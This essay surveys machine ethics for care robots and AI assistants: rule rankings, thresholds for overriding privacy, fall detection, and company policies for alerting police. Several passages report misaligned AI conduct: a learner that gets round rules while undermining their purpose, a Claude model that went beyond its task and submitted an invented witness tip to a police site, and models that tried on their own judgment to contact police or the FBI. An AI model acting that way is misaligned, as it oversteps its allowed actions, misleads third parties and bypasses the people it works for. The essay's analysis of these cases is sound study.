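Argumentation lets the system explain its choice by listing the arguments it accepted and what defeated the others. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it can end in a tie, and that stakeholders have to predict the sensitive situations in advance. People may also disagree about whether a life is in danger, so the third stage can start a new argument. Whoever writes the rules for that stage has considerable power over the outcome.

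Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest looking for an acceptable ranking of values in court decisions and a society's stories. They also discuss a minimum standard, under which people may not rank their own minor interests above someone else's more important ones. For example, a resident could not rank avoiding a moment's embarrassment above a neighbour's life. Several rankings may still meet this standard, and court decisions and stories are unlikely to include many conflicts like the one between a smoke alarm and a bedroom camera.

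*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines a Jiminy-style adviser with a system that learns by trial and error. Written rules are easy to inspect but work poorly in large, uncertain settings. Learning works better there, but nobody can be sure which rule the system has learned to favour in a conflict. In the combined system, arguments determine which rules apply, and the learner finds a way to complete its task within them.

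The combination risks what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which the learner finds a way to obey the rules while undermining their purpose. For example, R3 excuses the robot from calling if the user does not assent, so a robot that had to interrupt its cooking to make a call might learn to ask, "You don't want me to call anyone, do you?"

### Deciding before the robot is in use

People can settle a particular conflict themselves and write the result as a rule, instead of giving the robot a general method. Townsend and colleagues (2025) organise this work with a decision ladder, a diagram that psychologists and engineers use to break a decision into steps. Its left side covers working out what is happening, the top covers choosing what to do, and the right side covers doing it.

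When a timer signals that a dose is due and the user refuses it, the medicine robot recognises the refusal and checks whether the medicine is critical. It then follows a rule written in advance by people such as health professionals, carers and patients, who predict the consequences of each option and choose between preventing harm and respecting autonomy.

Critical medicines lead to one rule and non-critical medicines to another, each with an exception:

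| Medicine refused | Further fact | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as an asthma inhaler | Urgent | Gives it and calls for support within a minute |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Less urgent | Gives it and calls for support within two hours |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Fewer than ten refusals | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals | Calls for support and restarts the count |

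Preventing harm therefore ranks first for the inhaler, and autonomy for the vitamin.

The example also shows that a decision can change when people turn it into code. The plain-English version of the second rule requires the robot to wait two hours before giving the medicine. The formal version uses "within" two hours, which would let the robot act almost immediately.

A more serious gap is that the robot never checks whether the user is able to decide. An adult who understands the risk may refuse even a critical medicine, yet the first two rules require the robot to give it. They also combine giving the medicine and calling for support into a single event. If these were separate, the robot could call for support without giving a medicine the user had refused.

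Townsend and colleagues present these rules as an illustration. They had not yet asked stakeholders to fill in the ladder, and they recommend interviews as the next step. In the block of flats, interviews could replace the invented numbers. Before switching the system on, the company could ask each resident whether the system may look into their flat for a few seconds to confirm a fire. Many would probably agree, so the system would have far fewer refusals to override.

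### When a machine may refuse

A user's "don't call" is also an order, so a robot that calls anyway is disobeying. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask when a machine should refuse an order and when the user should be able to insist. They suggest that a machine could check whether the order is possible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social rule, and finally whether it is efficient. If the machine refuses, it must give its reasons.

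The user can insist if the order endangers only themselves, but not if it endangers the surroundings, because people nearby have not agreed to the risk. Under this rule, which resembles Mill's harm principle, the woman's refusal stands after her fall, but not once smoke threatens her neighbours. If the order would damage the machine or is merely inefficient, the user can insist only in an emergency.

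The scheme works less well for privacy. Slavkovik and colleagues would also let users override a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds, after discussing it with the machine and accepting liability. For example, a daughter might order the robot to send her a film of her mother in the bathroom. The robot refuses because the film would violate her mother's privacy, but the daughter insists and accepts liability. The scheme would then allow the film even though the mother hasn't agreed to it, while it protects the neighbours from smoke they haven't agreed to. Designers who adopt the scheme should therefore let users override only the rules that protect the users themselves.

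## How sure must a system be before it overrides privacy?

A ranking of rules is little help to a robot that doesn't know what is happening. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *Pro-Social Rule Breaking as a Benchmark of Ethical Intelligence in Socio-Technical Systems*, describe a care robot whose user has told it never to enter the bathroom. The robot must look after her and record information about her health every two minutes. Her bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 5 minutes. This time she has been inside longer than usual, and the robot hears nothing. She may be having a long bath or lying on the floor. Ramanayake and Nallur ask when the robot should go in, but leave the question open.

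### When to open the door

An answer needs two costs. Let V be the cost of a needless intrusion, and H the harm if the user needs help and the robot stays outside. Let p be the probability that she needs help. If the robot goes in, it does harm only when nothing is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)V. If it stays out, the expected cost is pH. Going in is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)V, or in other words when

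p > V / (V + H).

A fixed ranking that always put safety first would treat V as zero, and the robot would follow her in every time.

The next step is to estimate p, which takes some assumptions:

- The lengths of ordinary visits follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
- The user falls at the start of 1 visit in 1,000 and cannot get up.
- After a fall she is certain to stay inside in silence. Ordinary visits are silent too, so only the time tells the robot anything.

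Of 100,000 visits, 100 would be falls and 99,900 would be ordinary. As time passes, the ordinary visits end, so falls make up a growing share of the visits still in progress.

| Minutes inside | Ordinary visits still going on | Falls | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15,850 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 2,273 | 100 | 4% |
| 25 | 135 | 100 | 43% |

If H is 20 times V, the robot should go in when the probability passes 1/21, or 4.8%, which happens at about 20 minutes. If H is 100 times V, it should go in at about 16 minutes. The last column below assumes six visits a day.

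| H compared with V | Probability needed | When the robot goes in | Needless entries per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.8% | about 20 minutes | about 1 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | about 16 minutes | about 4 |
| 500 times | 0.2% | about 10 minutes | about 21 |

At 1,000 times, the robot should not wait outside at all.

Under these assumptions, the ratio of H to V is also the number of needless entries the robot makes for each fall it finds. Few people could say how many times worse a missed fall is than an intrusion, so designers can instead ask users how many needless entries they would accept for each time the robot found them after a fall.

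### How far the answer can move

One fall per 1,000 bathroom visits is probably too high an estimate for most people. In Fleming and Brayne's study of people over 90, the 110 participants had 265 reported falls in a year. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed films of 26 falls by three frail older people, and two of those falls happened in the bathroom. If the same share of falls in Fleming and Brayne's study happened in the bathroom, and each participant went there six times a day, they would fall on about one visit in 12,000. Two bathroom falls are too few for a reliable estimate, but 1 in 10,000 seems more realistic than 1 in 1,000.

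The bell curve is also a poor fit. With these figures it gives about one visit in 44 a length below zero, and it makes very long visits rarer than they probably are. A skewed curve (a lognormal distribution) with the same average and standard deviation allows for more of them. Changing one assumption at a time gives these probabilities of a fall:

| Minutes inside | Original assumptions | Fall on 1 visit in 10,000 | Skewed visit lengths |
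|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 25 | 43% | 7% | 6% |

The 43% figure at 25 minutes is therefore fragile. If H is 20 times V, either change moves the entry time from about 20 minutes to about 24. A few weeks of one user's records would give a better curve, but they would also be a log of her bathroom habits.

The probability of a fall also depends on what the robot knows about the user. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest testing the case with users who have been walking unusually all day, are prone to falls or have Alzheimer's disease. If the chance of a fall were 1 in 100, the probability would reach 6% after 15 minutes, and with H at 20 times V the robot should go in after about 14 minutes. If the robot would hear a thud or a cry in half of all falls, hearing neither would roughly halve the probability at 20 minutes, to about 2%.

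The formula also leaves out the option of waiting another minute, because it compares only going in now with never going in. Under the original assumptions, if the user is well at 20 minutes, she has a 39% chance of coming out during the next minute, which would spare her the intrusion. Waiting is better at that point unless an extra minute on the floor would do more than about nine times as much harm as an intrusion. At 25 minutes, waiting is better only if the extra minute would do less than about two-thirds as much harm as an intrusion. The robot's designers therefore need to know how quickly harm builds up, as well as how bad it could eventually become.

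V is not constant either. A tenth needless entry may upset the user far more than the first, and she may switch the robot off. The formula also treats overriding her instruction as one more harm to weigh, although a person's refusal can have a moral weight that a single number does not capture. The simplest way to respect her refusal is to ask her in advance how long the robot should wait. If she chooses 25 minutes, a robot that enters after that time is following her instructions.

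### What a delay costs

*Persons found in their homes helpless or dead* (1996) covers 367 people whom paramedics in San Francisco found over 12 weeks. Of the patients who had been helpless for less than an hour, 12% died, compared with 67% of those helpless for more than 72 hours. Among all the survivors, 62% could not go back to living independently. The delay may not have caused the whole difference in deaths, because the study covers every kind of collapse, and the illnesses that leave people unable to call for help may also be the most likely to kill them.

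Fleming and Brayne's results have a similar problem, because an injury can keep a person from getting up as well as result from lying on the floor. Of the 20 participants who lay there for an hour or more, 12 went to hospital because of a fall during the year. Serious injury was also much more common among these 20 than among the others who fell.

Some published figures are more alarming. *A Feasibility Study of the Use of Smartwatches* links lying on the floor for more than an hour with a 50% chance of death, even without a serious injury. A designer should not put that number into H. *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), the plan for a large English study, calls the published evidence on long waits "sparse and outdated" and the evidence on deaths inconclusive. The study's researchers planned to analyse about 115,000 ambulance calls, roughly 16,000 of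 them involving a long wait on the floor, and to look for the point at which the wait becomes harmful, which is the figure a robot's designers need.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a long wait. *Concept of the term long lie* (Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach, 2023) reviewed 22 studies and found definitions ranging from more than five minutes to more than an hour. On average, older people who fall wait 9 to 20 minutes for help. In two groups of patients who had been lying for an average of 19 hours or more, almost everyone had physical effects such as dehydration and muscle damage. These effects were less common in people who had been lying for about two hours.

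Most of the physical harm from an ordinary fall seems to build up over hours, so a robot can spend ten minutes finding out what has happened without adding much harm, provided it acts well within the hour. Ten minutes may be too long if the user is having a heart attack or has their head under water. No rule based on the length of a visit can deal with those emergencies. The robot would need some way to detect the event itself, such as a sensor that does not film.

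### Why a button is not enough

The robot may need to go in without being called, because users can't be relied on to call for help themselves. Many older people have a pendant or a bell to call with. Fleming and Brayne recorded 141 falls in which a person with an alarm was alone and could not get up. In 113 of them (80%), the person did not use the alarm. The person used it in only one of the 38 falls that led to more than an hour on the floor.

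The reasons varied. One participant had taken the pendant off at bedtime, fell while undressing and lay on the floor all night, until someone delivering a newspaper heard a call through the door intercom. Another was wearing the pendant but did not press it "for fear of being taken into hospital". A robot that relied on the alarm would have been unable to distinguish the first person, who was helpless, from the second, who was refusing help.

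When people did use their alarms, help usually came quickly, and only one or two of those 28 falls led to an hour on the floor. The three people in *Fall incidents unraveled* used an alarm much more often, in 14 of their 26 falls. Even so, a designer cannot assume that someone who hasn't pressed the button is safe.

### Asking before entering

A robot has options between waiting outside and walking in. It can start with a step that intrudes very little on the user and go further only if it gets no answer.

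| Stage | What the robot does | Cost to the user | What the robot may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks through the door whether she is all right | A short interruption | Whether she is conscious, and whether she wants help |
| Wait | Gives her a minute or two to reply | A little delay if she has fallen | Whether she was only slow to answer |
| Knock | Knocks loudly and says that it will soon check on her | A more insistent interruption | Whether she missed the question |
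| Check without video | Opens the door slightly and listens, or uses a motion sensor | Some loss of physical privacy, but no pictures | Whether she is moving, and where she is |
| Call | Contacts the person she has chosen | Somebody else learns that she may be in trouble | What a human being thinks should happen next |

Even the first question can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a user who is well fails to answer one time in ten, and a user who has fallen never answers. After 15 minutes, the probability of a fall is 0.6% under the original assumptions. If the robot then asks and gets no answer, the odds of a fall increase tenfold and the probability rises to about 6%. Without the question, the robot would have to wait almost six more minutes to reach the same probability. In reality, many people who have fallen can answer, and the robot then finds out at once.

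A second unanswered question would raise the probability to 39%, but only if the two silences were independent, which they rarely are. A user who has taken out her hearing aids or turned on the shower will miss both questions. Repeating the question more loudly may not help, so the next stage should reach her another way, such as by flashing the bathroom light.

Each stage can have its own threshold, because each has its own V. If H is 20 times V for an entry, and V for a question is a twentieth of V for an entry, then under the formula, the robot should ask once the probability passes 0.25%, at about 11 minutes. But it would then question her on 40% of ordinary visits, because that many last longer than 11 minutes. Each question is a minor nuisance, but the total could be intolerable. Starting at 15 minutes would be reasonable, since only one ordinary visit in six lasts that long.

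If the user answers "Go away", she is conscious and able to speak. The robot no longer has its main reason for going in, and entering would now mean overriding a refusal. If she groans or her answer makes no sense, the robot should move on to the next stage.

Wearable fall detectors use a shorter version of the same sequence. *A Feasibility Study of the Use of Smartwatches* describes the usual design, in which the device sounds an alarm, then sends a message or makes a phone call if the wearer does not switch the alarm off in time.

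Shortening this countdown brings help sooner but makes mistaken calls more likely. In *Fall incidents unraveled*, people who used their alarms took 70 seconds on average, and the slowest took 224. Cancelling a call is a different task from pressing a button for help, but those times suggest that a shaken person may need more than a minute to do either. With a 20-second countdown, the system could call an ambulance while someone was still looking for the cancel button. After an ordinary fall, waiting an extra minute would do little harm.

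### How often detectors are wrong

Countdowns matter because detectors make many mistakes in daily life. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* lists wearable detectors that caught between 87% and 100% of falls, almost all in controlled or simulated tests. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* covers 2,070 days of ordinary use, during which participants reported 37 falls and their phones detected 27 of them (73%). Six of the ten missed falls did not jolt the phone enough, in at least one case because the person was not carrying it. In three others, the person fell onto one knee.

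Even the 73% may be too generous, because it counts only the falls that people reported. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, found that a care facility's ordinary reports captured only 28.4% of the falls that video confirmed.

The phone system's totals imply between 35 and 45 false alarms, or about one for every 50 days of use. The phones analysed 14.9 million five-second clips of movement and wrongly reported a fall in only two or three per million, but real falls were even rarer, so more than half of all the alarms were false. As in the bathroom calculation, when emergencies are rare enough, most alarms will be false even if the detector is very good.

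Opinions about wearable detectors differ accordingly. *Are wearable devices effective for preventing and detecting falls*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that they are accurate and cheap, and notes that they can call for help when the wearer cannot press a button. It also says more evidence on costs and benefits is needed before health services adopt them widely. In *Colombian Stakeholder Perceptions and Recommendations Regarding Fall Detection Systems for Older Adults*, some health professionals and researchers who knew the devices called them unreliable because of false alarms and missed falls. One person who tested a wrist detector for *Online Fall Detection Using Wrist Devices* found the false alarms annoying, particularly while driving.

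A countdown lets the wearer cancel a false alarm before the device makes a needless call, but it does not make the detector more accurate. Designers should therefore report false alarms on the wrist separately from false calls, which intrude much more.

### Robots that bend a rule

Ramanayake and Nallur's own answer to the bathroom case comes from research on how people behave at work. They cite a 2006 study by Morrison, who used the term "pro-social rule breaking" for deliberately breaking a rule to benefit others, and found that 60% of the rule-breaking she examined was of this kind. For example, a lecturer may waive the penalty for a late essay when a student's relative has died. Ramanayake and Nallur argue that a machine that has to make human-like decisions must also be able to break rules for this reason, although this ability alone would not make it ethical.

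Ramanayake and Nallur later tested the idea in a computer simulation, comparing three robots in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. The first always obeyed its rules. The second ignored the rules and added up scores for the user's autonomy, the user's wellbeing and the robot's own battery level. The third normally obeyed its rules but could bend one if expert opinions on similar cases supported the action and the action fit the robot's "character", a group of settings that here gave wellbeing 9 out of 10 and autonomy 3.

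| What happens | Obeys its rules | Adds up scores | Bends rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| The user never comes out | Stays out | Goes in after more than two hours | Goes in after about 15 minutes |
| The user is well and comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in after about 15 minutes |

The robot that bends rules is clearly the best of the three if the user has collapsed, but in the last case it intrudes needlessly. Ramanayake and Nallur accept this as a failure and attribute it mainly to the robot's inability to see through the wall. With these visit lengths, about one ordinary visit in six lasts longer than 15 minutes, so the robot would often make this mistake. If the user falls on 1 visit in 1,000, going in at 15 minutes makes sense only if a missed emergency is at least about 160 times as bad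 as an intrusion.

When the user had a history of injuries in the bathroom, the robot went in ten minutes sooner. It would then enter at or before the end of an average visit and interrupt at least half of her ordinary visits, so telling it to stay out would give her very little privacy.

The timing also depends on the designers' choice of formula. The user's wellbeing score falls over time and reaches zero at 15 minutes, which is one standard deviation longer than the average visit. Past emergencies make the curve steeper but don't change when it reaches zero, so before then a user with a history of emergencies gets a higher wellbeing score than one without. Ramanayake and Nallur say that they made these functions for the simulator and that a real robot would need better ones.

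A greater limitation is that the simulated robot could only stay outside, go in or leave to charge its battery. It could not ask the user whether she was all right. Asking through the door would probably have settled the 20-minute case without any intrusion, and it would be hard to defend a robot that went in without asking first.

### What two ethicists thought

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) asked two ethicists to assess a robot built in the same way. This robot reminded people to take their medicine, so the ratings do not cover the bathroom case. If a user acknowledged a reminder but did not take the medicine, the robot could remind them again, record the missed dose or alert a care worker.

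The researchers gave the robot four characters, which differed in how much they valued autonomy and wellbeing and in how much risk they accepted, and tested each one in six situations. With a medicine such as insulin, where a missed dose can be fatal, all four promptly alerted the care worker. The characters differed more over a painkiller. If the user had not missed any earlier doses, a character that valued autonomy and tolerated risk eventually just recorded the missed dose, while one that put wellbeing first alerted the care worker after the user had twice acknowledged a reminder without taking the painkiller.

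The ethicists scored each result from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of the 48 scores, 37 were 4 or 5, and the average was 4.1. The only score below 3 went to a robot that kept reminding a user about a medicine of little importance. A staged response can therefore also be unacceptable if the robot repeats its mildest step indefinitely.

The scores are weak evidence that the robot acted rightly. There were only two raters, and the researchers asked them to consider the robot's character, its rules and the expert opinion. One ethicist gave two autonomy-focused robots a 3 for alerting the care worker about a medium-risk medicine, because robots with that character should have left more to the user. That score measures how closely the robots followed their settings and provides little evidence about whether anyone should have chosen those settings.

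### Guardrails in a running robot

A robot that bends rules decides for itself when to make an exception. Other designers prefer a guardrail that enforces the written rules exactly and leaves any changes to people. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes one called SLEEC@run.time, which works in a loop:

1. A monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions. For example, 26°C or more counts as "too warm".
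2. An enforcer checks the rules against these conditions and works out what the robot must do.
3. An executor turns each duty into tasks and sends them to the robot's own control software, which puts them ahead of whatever it had planned.

The researchers wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, the robot closes the door before a training session if the patient cares about privacy. If the room is too warm, the robot first asks permission to keep the door open.

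They then generated 750 situations at random and worked out the correct response to each. SLEEC@run.time chose the correct response every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, even though the robot had to communicate with a separate computer over Wi-Fi. Checking the rules took less than 2 milliseconds.

In 5,500 further tests with artificial rules, the checking time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. Checking a set of 40 rules with two clauses each still took only 15 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a robot's 15-minute wait outside a door.

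The perfect score shows that the software follows its rules as written, not that the rules are good. The researchers supplied each condition as true or false, so the score also doesn't show that a robot would recognise the situations correctly. A bathroom rule would need a condition such as "emergency likely", and the threshold V/(V + H) would set when the monitor reports it as true. The threshold would therefore be in the monitor, where people who review only the rules might never see it.

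The researchers also tried one rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, and the robot responded correctly. But this version did not yet handle time limits, so it could not have enforced a duty to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

The rule the researchers used on ARI responds in stages. If a patient stops exercising too early, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception is nested inside the one before it, so a patient who stops because of chest pain would get encouragement first. The researchers chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software. A rule for bathrooms or falls would be safer with a shortcut that takes the robot straight to the final stage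 when someone cries for help.

Casadei and colleagues propose another way to build exceptions into a running robot. Their program keeps a separate version of each action for every "unless" clause and switches between versions as conditions change, so the right version is already active when the trigger occurs. They have not published measurements of how well it works.

People can replace the rules in SLEEC@run.time while the robot is running, without rewriting its other software. According to *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a problem at any stage, from writing the rules to using the robot, can prompt such a change. If a user complained that the robot knocked too early, for instance, its operator could change the limit from 15 minutes to 20 the same day.

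It is less clear whether one user's wishes belong in these rules. De Sanctis and colleagues say that the rules express socially recognised values and leave out individual preferences, while the longer paper on SLEEC@run.time, by the same six researchers, allows for customised rules. A bathroom limit has to be personal, because a 20-minute visit is long for one person and normal for another. An operator could use the same rule for everyone and store each user's limit as a separate setting. Changing that limit can still create a conflict with another rule's deadline, so the operator should repeat the conflict check before sending the change to the robot.

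## When should an AI assistant alert relatives or the police?

Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT sometimes write that they want to die or to hurt somebody. The company that runs the assistant then has the same conflict as a care robot's designers, because it can raise an alarm only by revealing something about a private conversation. It also has less evidence than a robot, which can read a smoke detector and see a person on the floor. The company usually has only text, and a threat may come from someone planning a murder or someone writing a crime novel.

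OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set out its general position in September 2025 in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. Its chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that some of the company's principles conflicted. He wanted conversations with AI to have the same protection as conversations with doctors and lawyers, with some exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and OpenAI might pass the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, to human reviewers.

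For teenagers, Altman ranked safety above privacy and freedom. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. In the statement, Altman made no such promise about adults.

### Whom OpenAI alerts

OpenAI has since explained how a conversation can lead to a call to the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, the process has four steps:

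1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave for signs of danger or rule-breaking.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, including any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk using set criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.
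4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The user does not have to state a target, a method and a time to meet the threshold, because someone planning an attack may never mention all three. This makes the threshold harder to evade, but the result depends more on the reviewers' judgement.

OpenAI treats suicide differently. Its earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, explained that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The April post also mentions the police only for harm to others. For adults, the policy therefore resembles Mill's harm principle.

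Since May 2026, adults using ChatGPT have been able to nominate one adult for OpenAI to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The nominee has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then read the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they confirm the concern, OpenAI tells the contact in a short message that self-harm came up and asks them to check in, but shares no part of the conversation.

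| Who is in danger | Adult user | User under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | ChatGPT suggests helplines or emergency services, and OpenAI may alert a trusted contact | OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, and Altman's statement adds the authorities as a last resort |
| Other people | OpenAI tells the police if the risk is imminent and credible | OpenAI tells the police on the same terms, and also tells linked parents if the teenager breaks its rules on violence |

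The trusted contact is a good compromise because the user agrees to the alert in advance and can remove the contact at any time. It is similar to letting the care robot's user decide how long it should wait outside the bathroom. But it helps only people who set it up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to nominate. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service, and an hour's review would be far too slow for someone who had already taken an overdose. The feature is also unavailable in the shared accounts that employers and universities provide.

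Teenagers have less choice about who hears of their distress. OpenAI gives parents no access to the conversations and limits alerts to the information parents need to keep the teenager safe. Even a short alert could do harm if a parent's behaviour is causing the distress. Alerts also require the parent and teenager to have linked their accounts, so OpenAI may have no parent to contact if a teenager signed up alone.

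Treating minors differently also affects adults' privacy. OpenAI has to estimate each user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and Altman wrote that it would treat users as under 18 when in doubt. It may also ask for identification in some cases or countries, which Altman acknowledged would reduce adults' privacy.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

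OpenAI's staff debated whether to contact the police about a suspected Canadian shooter's chats, which described gun violence, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the suspect's account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

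OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February why the company had not referred the account. An automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had examined it, but they had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

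The letter followed a meeting with Canadian ministers two days earlier. In it, OpenAI promised to:

- keep revising its criteria for referrals, with advice from the Canadian government and outside experts
- set up direct contacts with the Canadian police
- direct users in distress to local helplines
- get better at detecting banned users who return
- review from time to time how sensitive its automated systems are to possible violence.

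O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account under the new criteria. The company had begun to loosen those criteria "several months" before the letter, so it probably made some of the changes before the shooting. If OpenAI had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned, it might have had a second chance to refer this one. A company that lowers its threshold for referral should review recent cases that fell just short of the old threshold, which are far fewer than the conversations it scans every day.

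It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because the police would have received the chats eight months beforehand and would have needed grounds to act on them. Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things in June 2025 and never hurt anyone. But the ban was a poor substitute for a referral, because it did not keep the user off ChatGPT and left the police unaware of the chats.

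Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. A few days later, OpenAI published its safety post, which Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, OpenAI's Brian Fishman repeated at the UK inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport that the account had not met the threshold, and said that referrals had improved since.

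Governments have also sued OpenAI. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that British Columbia filed suit in September 2026. The province wants the company to pay for mental health services and a new secondary school, and to release the chat logs. In October, the attorneys general of eight US states also sued, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. These cases put pressure on OpenAI to report more users.

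### False alarms among a billion users

More reporting will catch more dangerous people, but it will also expose many harmless ones. In an invented example, an assistant has a billion users, and one in a million is planning serious violence in a given week. The company's software flags 90% of those planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Human reviewers then refer 80% of the flagged planners and one in 1,000 of the flagged harmless users to the police.

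| Stage | People planning violence | Harmless people |
|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Referred to the police | 720 | about 1,000 |

Although the reviewers almost never mistake a harmless person for a dangerous one, 58% of the referrals concern harmless people. If only one user in ten million were planning violence, the share would rise to about 93%. Similarly, the rarer falls are, the larger the share of a fall detector's alarms that are false.

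Human review removes nearly all the false alarms in this example, but if each flagged conversation takes ten minutes to read, the company needs more than 4,000 full-time reviewers. They also read about a million private conversations a week that reveal no danger to anyone, so the review intrudes on far more people than the referrals do.

OpenAI refers far fewer people than this. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has a billion users, so that is about one referral for every five million. The low rate suggests a high threshold, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI referred the right people. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

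OpenAI reports suspected child sexual abuse material much more often. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports to the US clearing house for child protection in the first half of 2026. Software can check images against a list of known abuse images, but no list of sentences can identify a future killer. Governments made only 28 emergency requests for users' data in the same six months, so OpenAI cannot rely on the police to ask about a dangerous user first.

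OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not promised to include referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The reports would be especially useful if they also gave the share of referrals that the police found credible and the number of users who became violent after reviewers cleared them.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

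An AI system can also contact the police when there is nothing to report. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

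Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and nobody had asked it to report a crime. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Like some care robots' rules, these instructions were insufficient because they permitted something plainly undesirable. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

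The mistake went unnoticed for 72 days. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, stopped the automated tests and told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

Anthropic said this and similar incidents had minimal practical effect. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a witness. Both have a point. The tip wasted almost no police time, but officials did not explain why it went to spam, so they have given no reason to expect that future ones will too. A tip line that receives thousands of plausible but invented tips could easily miss a real witness.

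Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It also introduced measures to detect and block such actions, which stopped every reported case when the company tested them. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company is also changing its training. These precautions are sensible, but blocking known cases is easier than catching new ones.

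### When models decide to report

Unlike the Philadelphia model, some models have tried to raise an alarm without being asked. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* describes how Anthropic's models tried to contact the police or take other action when users asked for something that might be illegal. The article reports that this happened in research, with no known cases in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 noted that such behavior was possible.

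Claudius, a version of Claude that runs vending machines in Anthropic's offices, tried to contact the FBI in a test. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes the set-up, which Anthropic developed with the AI safety company Andon Labs. Employees request snacks and other goods by chat, and Claudius negotiates prices and orders from suppliers. Staff review its purchases and help when it gets stuck.

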